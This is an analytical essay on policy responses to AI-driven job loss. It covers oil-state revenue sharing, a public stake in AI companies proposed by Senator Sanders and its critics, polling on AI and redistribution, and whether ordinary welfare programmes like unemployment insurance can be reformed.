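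A government funded by oil may share the revenue or keep it. Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt, which gave Oman's rulers a reason to buy support. Drago and Laine doubt that this threat would help people in an automated economy, because cheap surveillance and armed drones could remove it, and a ruler who has bought off a revolt can later return to repression.

Norway shares its oil wealth more widely than either country, probably in part because it already had strong institutions when it found oil. It had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials and a working legal system. Drago and Laine cite research by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly strong democracies did not. That is a good reason to strengthen institutions before the money arrives.

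Norway is less useful as a test of whether a democracy can survive when it no longer needs its people, a situation no democracy has yet been in. Only about 30 percent of Norway's state revenue comes from oil, and the state still depends on its citizens' wages, skills and military service.

Irwin and colleagues conclude from the experience of the oil states that governments should pass a token tax before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. But the tax would raise money without preserving that incentive. A government that had stopped caring about its citizens could keep collecting the tax and spend the revenue on something else.

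### Fortunes that keep growing

Even if elections still matter, a few owners might become rich enough to dominate them. Trammell and Patel think that full automation would remove a natural limit on inequality. As long as tools need people to use them, a workshop with three workers gains a lot from its third hammer and almost nothing from its tenth. So as owners accumulate capital, its return falls and wages rise. If robots can use the hammers, owners can add robots along with hammers, and the return need not fall.

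Rich people also tend to save more and earn higher returns. Suppose one family has $1 billion that grows at 7 percent a year and another has $1 million that grows at 5 percent. The first is 1,000 times as rich now and would be about 2,600 times as rich in fifty years. Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income could settle at around 95 even if everyone saved the same share and earned the same return. The highest national figure they know of is 63, in South Africa in 2014.

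Trammell and Patel regard a steep worldwide tax on capital as almost the only remedy, and expect automation to make it harder to enforce. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and puts all new investment in one of them after the other raises its tax. At a return of 5 percent a year, the low-tax country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one after about eight years. At 100 percent, which they consider possible once robots build robots, that takes less than a year, so a tax haven could soon outgrow the countries that wanted to punish it.

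In other ways, automation should make redistribution easier while democracy lasts. Discouraging work would be less of a concern, and Trammell and Patel think voters see inherited capital as less deserved than wages.

Timing could decide which of these tendencies prevails. Dynan and colleagues suggest starting small, for instance with modest public purchases of shares that could grow later, because capital owners may gain the power to block a response while governments wait for proof. Trammell and Ho also expect the range of politically feasible options to shrink at some point. A small fund might be useful mainly because it would give millions of people a stake to defend before the fight over a larger one.

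### A tax on profits and a share of profits

A profits tax already gives the state a silent share in companies. If a company makes a profit of $100 and pays the American federal tax rate of 21 percent, the government receives $21. It would receive the same amount without the tax if it owned 21 percent of the shares and the company paid out all its profit.

If the company shifts 60 of its profit to a subsidiary in a country with no corporate tax, the tax falls to 8.40. A shareholder with 21 percent still has a claim to 21, because the company owns the subsidiary. Companies avoid tax to leave more for their shareholders, and the public would be one of them. But founders who control a company can reduce what other shareholders receive by paying themselves huge salaries, selling its patents cheaply to another firm they own, or never paying a dividend.

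*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* finds that, in its model, taxing capital to fund a basic income produces the same distribution of after-tax income as giving everyone shares. The paper predicts that the tax would be harder to sustain, because capital owners would evade it and lobby for the basic income to grow more slowly than their profits. If a basic income starts at half of all capital income and rises by 3 percent a year while capital income rises by 10 percent, it drops to about a quarter of capital income within ten years, even if nobody votes to abolish it. Income from shares would keep pace automatically, although the paper warns that people must not be able to sell their shares, or ownership would become concentrated again.

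| | Tax on all profits | Broad public fund | Half of each large AI company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Avoidance | Companies can report profits abroad | Little, but insiders can divert profits | Board seats make diversion harder |
| Reversal | A new law can cut the rate | A new law can sell the shares or stop payments | The same, with powerful former owners eager to buy |
| Risk | Spread across all companies | Spread across many companies | Concentrated in one industry |
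| Control | Through law only | Small if managers stay passive | Large |

Dynan and colleagues expect ownership to be harder to reverse than a tax rate, but governments have reversed it before. In 1976 the Swedish union economist Rudolf Meidner proposed that companies issue new shares worth a fifth of their profits each year to union-run funds. Sweden adopted a much weaker version from 1984, in which taxes paid for the shares, and a new government abolished the funds in the early 1990s. Britain, which found North Sea oil at about the same time as Norway, sold its state oil company in the 1980s.

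How a fund gets its shares also affects the risk. If the government borrows $1 trillion at 4 percent to buy shares that return 7 percent, it gains $30 billion a year. If the shares instead lose half their value, it still owes $1 trillion but holds shares worth only $500 billion.

### Norway's fund and Alaska's dividend

Norway taxes oil profits at 78 percent and also owns oil fields and two-thirds of the oil company Equinor. The money goes into a fund that invests only abroad. In an average year, the government aims to spend about 3 percent of the fund's value through its ordinary budget, on schools, hospitals and pensions rather than cash payments to citizens. The fund holds over $390,000 per citizen, so 3 percent is nearly $12,000 each.

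Alaska's constitution protects the capital of the state's oil fund but not the yearly dividend. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money for the dividend, so residents each received around $1,000 instead of $2,000. The state's supreme court upheld the veto the following year. The public still owned the fund, but people who relied on the dividend lost half of it about as easily as they could have lost an ordinary benefit.

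### Senator Sanders's bill

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the 50 percent tax on AI companies in June 2026 as a one-time transfer of shares. The design comes from *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, in which the law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz point out that taxes don't have to be paid in cash. In 1929 the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to restore its oyster beds.

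In their version, a company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to a public fund. The company would keep all its cash and equipment, but an investor who had owned 10 percent would own 5 percent. Seven commissioners would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would nominate them from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them.

The tax would apply to any company with at least $200 million a year in AI revenue, so it could reach well beyond OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Companies with other businesses would have to split off their AI operations. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026), companies would also have to give the government half of any new shares they issued, including those they use to pay staff. Axios' first practical objection is that the number of AI companies is "massive".

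Senator Bernie Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that paying out 5 percent of the fund each year would give everyone in America more than $1,000. Bruenig, counting only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's Gemini business, puts the transfer at over $1 trillion. A 5 percent payout on $1 trillion would be about $150 per person a year.

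Fast-growing companies rarely pay large dividends, so the fund might have to sell shares to make these payments. If it sold a twentieth of its holdings each year, a 50 percent stake would shrink to about 30 percent in ten years. At that pace the fund would soon lose its equal say in the companies, although Bearer-Friend and Polcz think it could sell shares regularly without losing influence.

The tax is also not strictly a one-time event, because Newsday reports that new companies would owe it once they reached the revenue threshold. Suppose investors put $100 million into a start-up that has a one in ten chance of being worth $1.2 billion and is otherwise worth nothing. On average they get back $120 million. If the government will take half the shares of a successful company, that average falls to $60 million, and they don't invest. A one-time tax on existing companies alone would avoid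 this problem if investors believed Congress would never repeat it.

The bill had no cosponsors when Sanders introduced it (Fortune, 2026), but public stakes have support elsewhere. President Donald Trump has proposed that the government take stakes in AI companies, and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, would use such shares to fund the new investment accounts for children. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, favours a smaller public stake. Bearer-Friend and Polcz warn that voluntary deals would probably give the public non-voting shares in return for undisclosed favours.

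### Too much power over companies, or too little

Critics on the left and right disagree about what the government would do with its shares. In *Just Say No to Bernie Sanders's AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Baker fears that the government would have too much power. He argues that Trump has used the government to enrich his family and silence critics, so progressives should not give him half of the AI industry. Baker also believes that AI shares are in a bubble and that the fund would give more money to billionaires. Under the bill, the government would pay nothing for the shares, so the bubble is a weaker objection than it would be if the government were buying them. It is still a good reason not to make people's living standards depend on the payout.

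The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University that generally favours free markets, points to a 1930s dispute over whether the large reserve envisaged in the original Social Security Act should one day buy company shares. Senator Arthur Vandenberg, who supported the programme, objected that this would concentrate too much power in Washington. Congress restricted the reserve to government bonds and, within four years, had largely abandoned the plan to build it. Hoover favours Canada's public pension fund as a model. That fund has an independent board, and its rules can be changed only with broad agreement among the national and provincial governments. An American fund created by an ordinary law would have no such protection.

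Hoover also stresses that AI, unlike oil, depends on continued innovation. If a tax delays investment, oil stays in the ground, but researchers and start-ups can move elsewhere. The start-up example supports this objection, but it applies more to the bill's threshold than to public ownership in general.

Other critics fear that the government would be too gentle with AI companies. The journalist Hamilton Nolan, in *An AI-Funded Sovereign Wealth Fund Is Dangerous*, believes citizens would start to think like investors and tolerate lost jobs and other harms for the sake of their dividends. If a safety rule cut the fund's payouts by 10 percent, someone with a $1,000 dividend would lose $100, which many people might accept, but someone living on a $20,000 dividend would lose $2,000. The conflict would therefore be worst when people live on their dividends, which is the scenario for which they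 most want a fund. Nolan would regulate and tax the companies instead, and points out that a government that issues its own currency can send people money without owning shares, but accepts that inflation limits how much it can spend without taxing.

Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, share Nolan's concern and argue that Norway's dependence on oil companies has held back its climate policy. They propose taxing data centres' energy use and having governments build public AI models that compete with private ones, as Switzerland has done with Apertus. By their own account, Apertus does not seriously compete with leading models on performance, so it would do little yet to hold down prices or spread profits.

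Bruenig answered such critics for the People's Policy Project (2026). He argues that private ownership does not protect companies from the state, since Trump has pressured the broadcaster CBS and made Anthropic withdraw a model without owning either company. The government does own businesses such as the postal service and the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company, but Trump has done little with them beyond stopping the outsourcing of some computing jobs. Bruenig also finds it contradictory to fear both that the state would interfere too much as an owner and that it would care only about profit. He thinks the outcome depends on the officials in charge.

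The first point is persuasive, but the two fears are compatible. A government could weaken safety rules to raise its dividends and also use its board seats to punish a company that offended the president. Bruenig recommends public ownership partly because it allows faster and more precise control than regulation, but the same speed and precision make it dangerous if a government abuses that control. The example of a power company is weak evidence of what a president might do with a leading AI developer.

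Public ownership is thus a better defence against private owners who capture the government than against a government that no longer needs its citizens. In the second case, the government that people had reason to fear would own the fund. Giving the shares to individuals would help somewhat, but their ownership would still depend on courts to enforce it.

### An old instrument or a new one

Bruenig points out that the bill would not really create a wealth fund. Norway holds its broad portfolio of foreign investments separately from its large stakes in particular companies, such as Equinor and the telephone company Telenor (54 percent). A half stake in each leading AI company would resemble the second kind of holding. Both kinds are long established, as are the American public enterprises that Bruenig lists, so a broad American fund would still be an existing instrument borrowed from abroad.

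The fund's financing is less familiar. The Sanders tax would apply only to the AI industry, though everyone would receive the dividend it pays for. Norway's oil tax is a precedent for singling out one industry, and Meidner's plan in Sweden is a precedent for collecting shares. But Sweden never adopted the plan's compulsory share transfers, which would have been gradual and applied to profitable companies in general.

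Baker too would collect shares, requiring every company to hand over non-voting stock in proportion to the corporate tax rate, so that a 25 percent tax would give the public a 25 percent stake. He counts this among the "old remedies", and it is a general instrument, though in an unusual form. It would give the president no votes to misuse. It would also cover more of the capital that matters if human labour lost its value. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* predicts that AI software's share of income would eventually shrink towards zero, while the owners of computers, robots and other physical capital received nearly everything. A fund that held shares only in the companies that make AI models could then miss most of the income it was meant to share.

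## Whether the demand for new policy reflects poor policymaking

Bruenig wrote the March 2026 essay in response to a poll in which Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works with Democrats, asked Americans how the government should handle unemployment caused by AI. He cared less about the answers than about the questions' assumption that AI's distributive effects need new solutions. He called this "exotic discussion" a sign of "our deeply impoverished policymaking environment".

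The claim that the demand for new policy reflects poor policymaking is about the people who propose taxes and benefits. It is separate from the claim that existing instruments will be enough, and either could be true without the other. An idea can also be sound whatever prompted it. If Congress made extensions of unemployment insurance automatic only because a frightening essay about AI was circulating in Washington, unemployed people would still receive the extended benefits in the next recession.

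Bruenig doesn't define the "policymaking environment", which could mean two things. Analysts, pollsters and politicians may not know what other countries do, in which case a good briefing on Norway would help. Or they may know, but Congress can't pass it. A briefing wouldn't change that, and it might be sensible to look for an unfamiliar idea that could attract different supporters.

Sanders and Schneier (2026) argue in *Separating AI's Technological Problems From its Capitalism Problems* that AI has arrived in political and economic systems that were not designed for it and are already failing. They therefore want structural reform, whereas Bruenig wants the well-known programmes.

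### What the critique has to show

The case for familiar instruments supports Bruenig's criticism of the people who want new ones only if all five claims in this table are true.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary instruments are adequate | General benefits and taxes protect living standards even after large, lasting losses | Losses that no affordable general benefit could cover |
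| The novel parts of proposals add nothing | A general instrument does the same job equally well | A measure that works only because it singles out AI |
| Weak policymaking explains the demand | Demand is strongest where welfare states and legislatures are weakest | Demand follows forecasts about AI, in strong and weak welfare states alike |
| New ideas crowd out ordinary reform | Reform bills lose sponsors, money or attention to AI plans | Reform bills gain support because of AI |
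| Ordinary reform can pass | Legislatures are expanding general programmes | Legislatures are cutting them or letting them lapse |

Good benefits clearly reduce the harm from ordinary job loss, but nobody has tried them during a permanent fall in the demand for labour.

Most of the benefits in the main AI plans are old ideas, and usually only the tax that would pay for them is specific to AI. But some measures depend on singling out AI. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) sorts responses into "brakes" on automation, "steers" for employers and workers, "buffers" such as unemployment insurance, and "shifts" such as a shorter working week. In 2025 Illinois applied a brake by prohibiting the use of AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals. Unemployment insurance couldn't prevent that replacement, because it pays people after they lose their jobs.

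Such laws are only a small problem for Bruenig's argument. They serve partly to protect students and patients from bad service, which falls under what he calls the direct effects of AI, and he accepts that those effects may need specific remedies. The laws would be a bigger problem if states began to use them mainly to preserve incomes.

### What Americans told pollsters

The poll that annoyed Bruenig appears in Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026). The firm surveyed 6,594 people through online panels on 11 March 2026, and most of its questions made them choose between two positions.

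| Subject | More popular option | Less popular option | Other answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How to protect Americans from AI job losses | Create good-paying jobs: 54% | Give people money directly: 17% | Don't intervene: 15%; not sure: 14% |
| Who should pay for a programme to protect workers | The companies that profit most from AI: 49% | People with more than $50 million in assets: 27% | Not sure: 25% |
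| What to put first as AI grows | Jobs and basic benefits for displaced workers, even if tech companies profit less: 58% | Incentives for tech companies to innovate, even if jobs disappear: 20% | Not sure: 22% |
| AI profits | Limit them, and make companies responsible for jobs that AI eliminates: 55% | Allow whatever the free market allows: 24% | Not sure: 21% |

Bruenig has a point about the questions. They offered no obvious answer for people who wanted better unemployment insurance for everybody or a higher tax on all company profits.

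The answers are more conventional than the questions. Governments have created jobs for the unemployed since at least the 1930s. The result is more awkward for Bruenig than for the pollsters, because cash benefits are a large part of his own programme and only 17 percent chose direct income support. The wording probably lowered that share, since "Give people money directly" sounds like payment for doing nothing, and few people would describe a pension that way.

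Bruenig reports that 49 percent favoured a special tax on "AI profiteers" but doesn't mention that the alternative was a wealth tax. The result shows that an AI tax is more popular than a wealth tax for helping people who lose their jobs to AI, not that half of Americans think AI needs a tax of its own. The AI tax was chosen by 47 percent of Kamala Harris's voters and 50 percent of Donald Trump's, while the wealth tax was chosen by 33 percent of Harris voters and only 20 percent of Trump voters. If that pattern holds in Congress, which is far from certain, an AI levy might be easier to pass than a general tax on the rich.

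Mentioning AI also seems to increase people's anxiety. In the same survey, 56 percent were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job in the next year because of AI, but only 52 percent were concerned about losing one for any reason. The first figure should be lower, since the second question also covers jobs lost to AI. The gap is small, but it fits Bruenig's suspicion that an AI label makes a familiar risk look new.

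ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) rejects the Blue Rose report as a messaging document for the Democratic Party, because its last slide is about which videos win Democrats the most support. That is a fair description of the slide. It isn't a reason to throw out answers to questions whose full wording Blue Rose published, though some of that wording is loaded. (Not many people will stand up for "unlimited profits".)

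The sample video script on that slide may be the best evidence for Bruenig's diagnosis. It says, without a source, that AI "is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years. It promises anyone who loses a job to AI a new one, with income protected up to $250,000, guaranteed health care and protected housing, all paid for by corporations and billionaires. Protecting an average income of $60,000 for the 8.5 million extra unemployed in Anthropic's middle scenario would cost about $510 billion a year, and doing so after a loss of 75 percent of jobs would cost many times that. Guaranteed health care, however, is an ordinary social democratic policy.

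Other surveys suggest that people like both new and existing kinds of policy. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) surveyed 1,000 people, who could choose as many measures as they liked. Of these, 39.9 percent chose a dividend for all Americans from a tax on AI companies and data centres, 37.3 percent chose free retraining, and 36.3 percent chose easier access to unemployment benefits. With a margin of error of 3.1 points, support for the three was similar, which suggests that unemployment benefits are about as popular as the dividend when pollsters include them as an option.

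People also agree more readily with a proposal when they don't have to pick it from a list. Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act* describes a poll in which 84 percent supported free training for workers displaced by AI. Even the least popular idea, a tax on large companies that replace workers with AI, got 69 percent. *Milken-Harris Poll* (Kornbluh and Rodney, 2026) reports that 80 percent of Americans want AI workforce programmes now. Such results show goodwill more than a considered preference for AI-specific policy.

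The preference for jobs doesn't depend on AI. Verasight's *A jobs guarantee funded by high-income taxes has broad support* (2026) found 65 percent in favour of a federal job for any American who wants one, paid for by an extra 5 percent income tax on people who earn over $200,000. Support was 75 percent in a separate group told that the tax would apply only to incomes above $1 million. The job guarantee and the tax are both general instruments, and they polled higher than anything on the June list, although the formats aren't comparable.

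Blue Rose also asked 12,000 Americans to imagine that robots and AI did almost all paid work, in a survey reported in Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*. When asked who should own the machines, respondents most often said that every citizen should own an equal share, and even more people wanted AI companies' profits shared with the public. Trump voters were somewhat more supportive of private ownership, but more of them favored broad sharing than private ownership.

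Most respondents did not welcome a life without work. Even among younger people and nonvoters, the groups most attracted to it, fewer than 30 percent thought being free to pursue their interests would be good. Respondents preferred a jobs guarantee to UBI overall, though people who had voted Democratic in both 2020 and 2024 leaned more towards UBI. Ramamurti, a former economic adviser to President Biden, concludes that policymakers should work out how a jobs guarantee could operate.

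That would be an odd policy for an economy in which machines did everything, since the government would have to invent work for most adults. But the respondents have only known a world where a job brings money, company and respect, and they may change their minds if that changes. The equal ownership they support is closer to Bruenig's programme than to anything exotic.

### Fear of AI and support for redistribution

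Surveys can't show whether worry about AI makes people want more redistribution, because people who worry about AI may have wanted it anyway. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested this with an experiment on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. They randomly assigned people to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced political statement about AI and automation, or no statement.

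Fear increases the demand for policy of some kind. Among respondents who read no statement, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. Reading a pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and a balanced one raised it by 4.0, while an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

Battiston and colleagues asked people to choose their preferred policy from nine, and counted minimum wages, a universal income, lower taxes on labour and higher unemployment benefits as redistribution. All three statements slightly raised support for redistribution, including the one that promised higher productivity and new jobs. Fear is probably not the reason, since the optimistic statement had the same effect. Reading anything about the subject may have prompted people to form a view.

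Fear had a clearer effect on support for the robot tax, which was significantly higher among readers of the pessimistic statement than among readers of the optimistic one. Battiston and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Massimo Anelli and others showed workers videos of a language model doing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. The videos changed support for an automation tax and for AI regulation, but not for classic redistribution.

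These experiments suggest that people demand AI-specific policy because they focus on the source of a threat, which is a simpler explanation than poor policymaking. An accountant who has just watched software do the accounts thinks about the software rather than the replacement rate of unemployment insurance, just as people who live near a polluting factory want something done about the factory. That instinct doesn't make an AI tax good policy, but it would exist even if policymaking were excellent.

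The demand may also be weaker than the polls suggest. Almost 43 percent of all participants said they would sign an online petition on the subject, but only about 3 percent did. The experiment took place before most of the AI advances and layoff announcements that have since alarmed people.

### Uncertainty, scale and timing

American policymaking was hardly better in 2023 than in 2026, so poor policymaking can't explain why the proposals came when they did. According to Brookings, AI's effects on workers were "not on the policy agenda at all" just before the 2024 presidential election, even though both candidates presented themselves as champions of workers. The proposals came in 2026, after AI had improved rapidly, leading developers had issued warnings, and the public had become more anxious.

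It was also an election year, which partly supports Bruenig's diagnosis. Candidates need ideas that fit in a speech, and Brookings complains that the competition for voters has produced "a soup, not a plan". The ideas range from unemployment insurance to public wealth funds, and they address different problems over very different periods. Someone who lost a job last month can't wait twenty years for a fund to grow. Policymakers who treat these ideas as competing answers to one question are making the kind of mistake Bruenig describes.

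Uncertainty is a reasonable motive for wanting some policy before the harm appears, but a poor one for wanting a narrow policy. Gimbel made this argument against help for particular occupations, and Dynan and colleagues also conclude that the most valuable policies are the ones that work in several of their scenarios. So uncertainty can explain the number of proposals, but people who had thought it through would mostly propose general instruments.

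The scale of the forecasts better explains the bolder ideas. According to Free Systems, the economic shock that AI leaders predict has no precedent in modern American history. Dario Amodei thinks AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. A senator who believes that, and who remembers how badly unemployment offices coped in 2020, could consider a UBI without being ignorant. Bruenig and the senator may disagree mainly about the forecast, or about how much an unemployment system can handle.

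### Germany and Finland

If a thin welfare state and poor policymaking produce exotic ideas, countries with strong welfare states should produce fewer of them, because people with a good safety net should have less to fear from moving between jobs. According to a line above the Jacobin version of Bruenig's argument, moving workers between jobs can be a disaster in a society "without an egalitarian welfare state".

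Germany is a useful test because its leaders have been discussing basic income even though the country already supports people who lose their jobs. A laid-off worker usually gets 60 percent of their previous take-home pay, or 67 percent with children, for up to a year, and then a means-tested minimum income. In October 2026, the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, wanted to keep examining basic income as a response to upheaval in the labour market, according to *Wildberger will Grundeinkommens-Konzept weiter prüfen* (2026). On 2 November, Walsroder Zeitung's *KI frisst Arbeitsplätze* (2026) reported that a journalist at a government digital summit had asked Chancellor Friedrich Merz whether Germany would need a basic income if AI destroyed jobs.

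The official position of Merz's party, the centre-right CDU, would have been to reject the idea. Merz said that he had always been reserved about it and saw its many disadvantages, but that AI would change work so fundamentally that Germany would have to think about such questions in the coming years. He was answering a reporter, not making a government proposal. His answer is still striking from a conservative chancellor, and the weak American safety net can't explain it.

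Measured harm doesn't explain the discussion either. ntv's *IAB-Studie* (2026) reported in October that a German labour research institute had found no significant job losses from AI in the country so far. Andrea Nahles, the head of the federal employment agency, expects AI to eliminate 800,000 jobs over fifteen years and create about as many, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Nahles* (2026). That is about 53,000 losses a year among some 46 million workers. *AI, the Future of Work* (Mureithi, 2026), an article for a network that campaigns for basic income, points out that the people who lose the old jobs may not have the skills for the new ones. That is true, but retraining and unemployment insurance exist to help people in that position.

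Germany has a specific reason to worry about funding, because wage contributions pay for most of its pensions, health care and unemployment insurance. Some Germans have therefore suggested an AI tax to support social insurance. Kipper (2026) asked experts about the idea in *Experten zerlegen Vorstoß zur KI-Steuer*, and they rejected it, arguing that the tax misses the cause of the system's crisis, threatens medium-sized firms and harms competitiveness.

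Specialists in Germany rejected a politician's exotic idea, which a defender of Bruenig could take as a sign that the system there works. But American specialists, including Bruenig, also reject exotic ideas. The defender could instead argue that German policymaking must be impoverished too, but then any country that discusses a new idea would count as evidence for the critique, and it would no longer be of much use for understanding AI policy.

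In 2017 and 2018, well before ChatGPT, Finland's government paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month whether or not they found work. It wanted to see whether a simpler benefit would suit a changing labour market and encourage people to take jobs, and it did not make the payment permanent. A Nordic welfare state thus tested something close to a basic income because it was dissatisfied with its existing benefits rather than because it lacked them.

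The survey evidence is mixed. Battiston and colleagues found similar attitudes and similar responses to their statements in all three countries, although the American safety net is much weaker than the German one. That counts against the idea that weak protection drives the demand. But Brookings cites Stanford University's annual AI Index, which finds that negative feeling about AI is far stronger in the United States than elsewhere. A poor safety net could be one reason, but so could data centres, distrust of technology companies and a bitter election campaign.

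### Whether new ideas crowd out old reforms

A UBI proposal could hurt ordinary reform by diverting money or attention from it. Sperling makes the argument about money in *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age*. Andrew Yang's UBI would cost over $3 trillion a year, and Sam Altman's version about $3.6 trillion. Sperling calculates that for roughly $1 trillion less, the country could help pay for 20 million jobs in fields such as care and counselling, give working families with young children $10,000, pay $10,000 wage bonuses, and offer wage insurance or training support to 50 million people a year.

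The comparison shows what a UBI would displace if Congress passed one. Congress is nowhere near doing so, so a UBI isn't crowding out any spending now. Even on the left, enthusiasm is limited. Semafor reported that when the liberal group Groundwork published a poll on AI in August 2026, its spokesman, Alex Jacquez, dismissed the idea that UBI was the answer.

The remaining factor is attention. Unemployment insurance is the natural test because almost everyone who favours general instruments wants to repair it. The need for repair was obvious long before AI. In April 2021, after the pandemic had exposed the system's weaknesses, Senators Ron Wyden and Michael Bennet published a draft overhaul that already included a jobseeker's allowance. Congress didn't pass it, and interest faded. Gimbel explains in The Argument that the failures of unemployment insurance are "not a national story" when fewer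 people rely on it.

AI has renewed interest in the subject. Wyden's 2026 drafts revive the allowance alongside the AI-only Transition Wages, so one sponsor backs both the old reform and the new idea. Equitable Growth cites possible AI job losses as a reason to enact help for workers now. Reformers also put AI in their titles, which they would be unlikely to do if it were crowding out reform.

Sperling also expects fear of AI to greatly increase the number of Americans who see a stronger safety net as something for themselves and their children, because a lawyer who never expected to need unemployment insurance may now imagine claiming it. That is plausible, though the video experiment found no such shift towards ordinary redistribution.

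More attention has not yet produced much policy. In June 2026, Brookings described Washington as mostly at an impasse over AI and jobs. The following month, the conservative think tank AEI reported that the Trump administration was threatening to use "every available enforcement tool" to make states protect unemployment benefits against fraud. Less fraud would be welcome and might make the programme easier to defend, but tighter checks can delay payments to honest claimants and do nothing for people whom the insurance excludes. The push is probably more a response to pandemic-era fraud than a result of interest in a token tax.

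On the evidence so far, AI has strengthened the case for repairing unemployment insurance but has not led to repairs. The crowding-out argument is the weakest part of the critique.

### Whether ordinary reform can pass

In an introductory note to Bruenig's essay, John Thomason writes that whether Americans will use the tools they have is "another matter entirely". The Argument's essay on sweatshops likewise describes the sensible choices as fairly clear but expresses serious worry about whether the country will make them, even though elections should give politicians a strong reason to share the gains from AI.

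Recent history justifies the worry. In 2021 Congress raised the child tax credit to as much as $3,600 per child and paid it monthly, even to families without earnings, which made it resemble Norway's child benefit. Child poverty fell to 5.2 percent by the government's broader measure. Congress let the expansion lapse after a year, and the rate rose to 12.4 percent in 2022. Noahpinion counts this among the failures of the progressive programme of those years, arguing that cash benefits never won broad support and that the taxes on billionaires meant to fund the programme "never happened". Millionaires would have been easier to tax, but many had become Democratic voters.

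In July 2025 Congress extended large tax cuts and reduced spending on Medicaid and food assistance. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the law would leave the poorest tenth of households about $1,200 a year worse off and the richest tenth about $13,600 better off, and that 10 million more people would lack health insurance by 2034. Many adults on Medicaid will also have to show 80 hours a month of work, training or volunteering, generally from January 2027. A childless 30-year-old who loses a job to AI could therefore also lose health insurance, unless they meet the requirement another way or qualify for an exemption.

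Bruenig can fairly cite that law as evidence of an impoverished policymaking environment. A country that expects AI to put people out of work and still cuts their health insurance is failing to use solutions it already knows. But the law also weakens the practical side of the critique, because while Congress is dismantling the existing programs, it's hard to tell people to use them instead of inventing new ones.

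New tools would not necessarily do better. An AI dividend needs votes from the same Congress as a child benefit, and the Sanders bill had no cosponsors when it was introduced. Novelty helps only if it attracts people who would vote against the ordinary version. The even support for an AI tax among Harris and Trump voters suggests that it might, as does Trump's interest in public stakes in AI companies, though neither the tax nor the stakes have yet become a law that pays anyone.

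The 2025 law created one new instrument, investment accounts for children, with $1,000 from the government for each child born from 2025 to 2028. Anthropic now wants to extend these accounts to adults. The legislators who approved them also cut Medicaid. Brookings finds similar support in both parties for wider ownership and for apprenticeships, an ordinary reform that employers like. The accounts and apprenticeships are much smaller than the programmes Congress cut, and $1,000 in an index fund does not replace health coverage.
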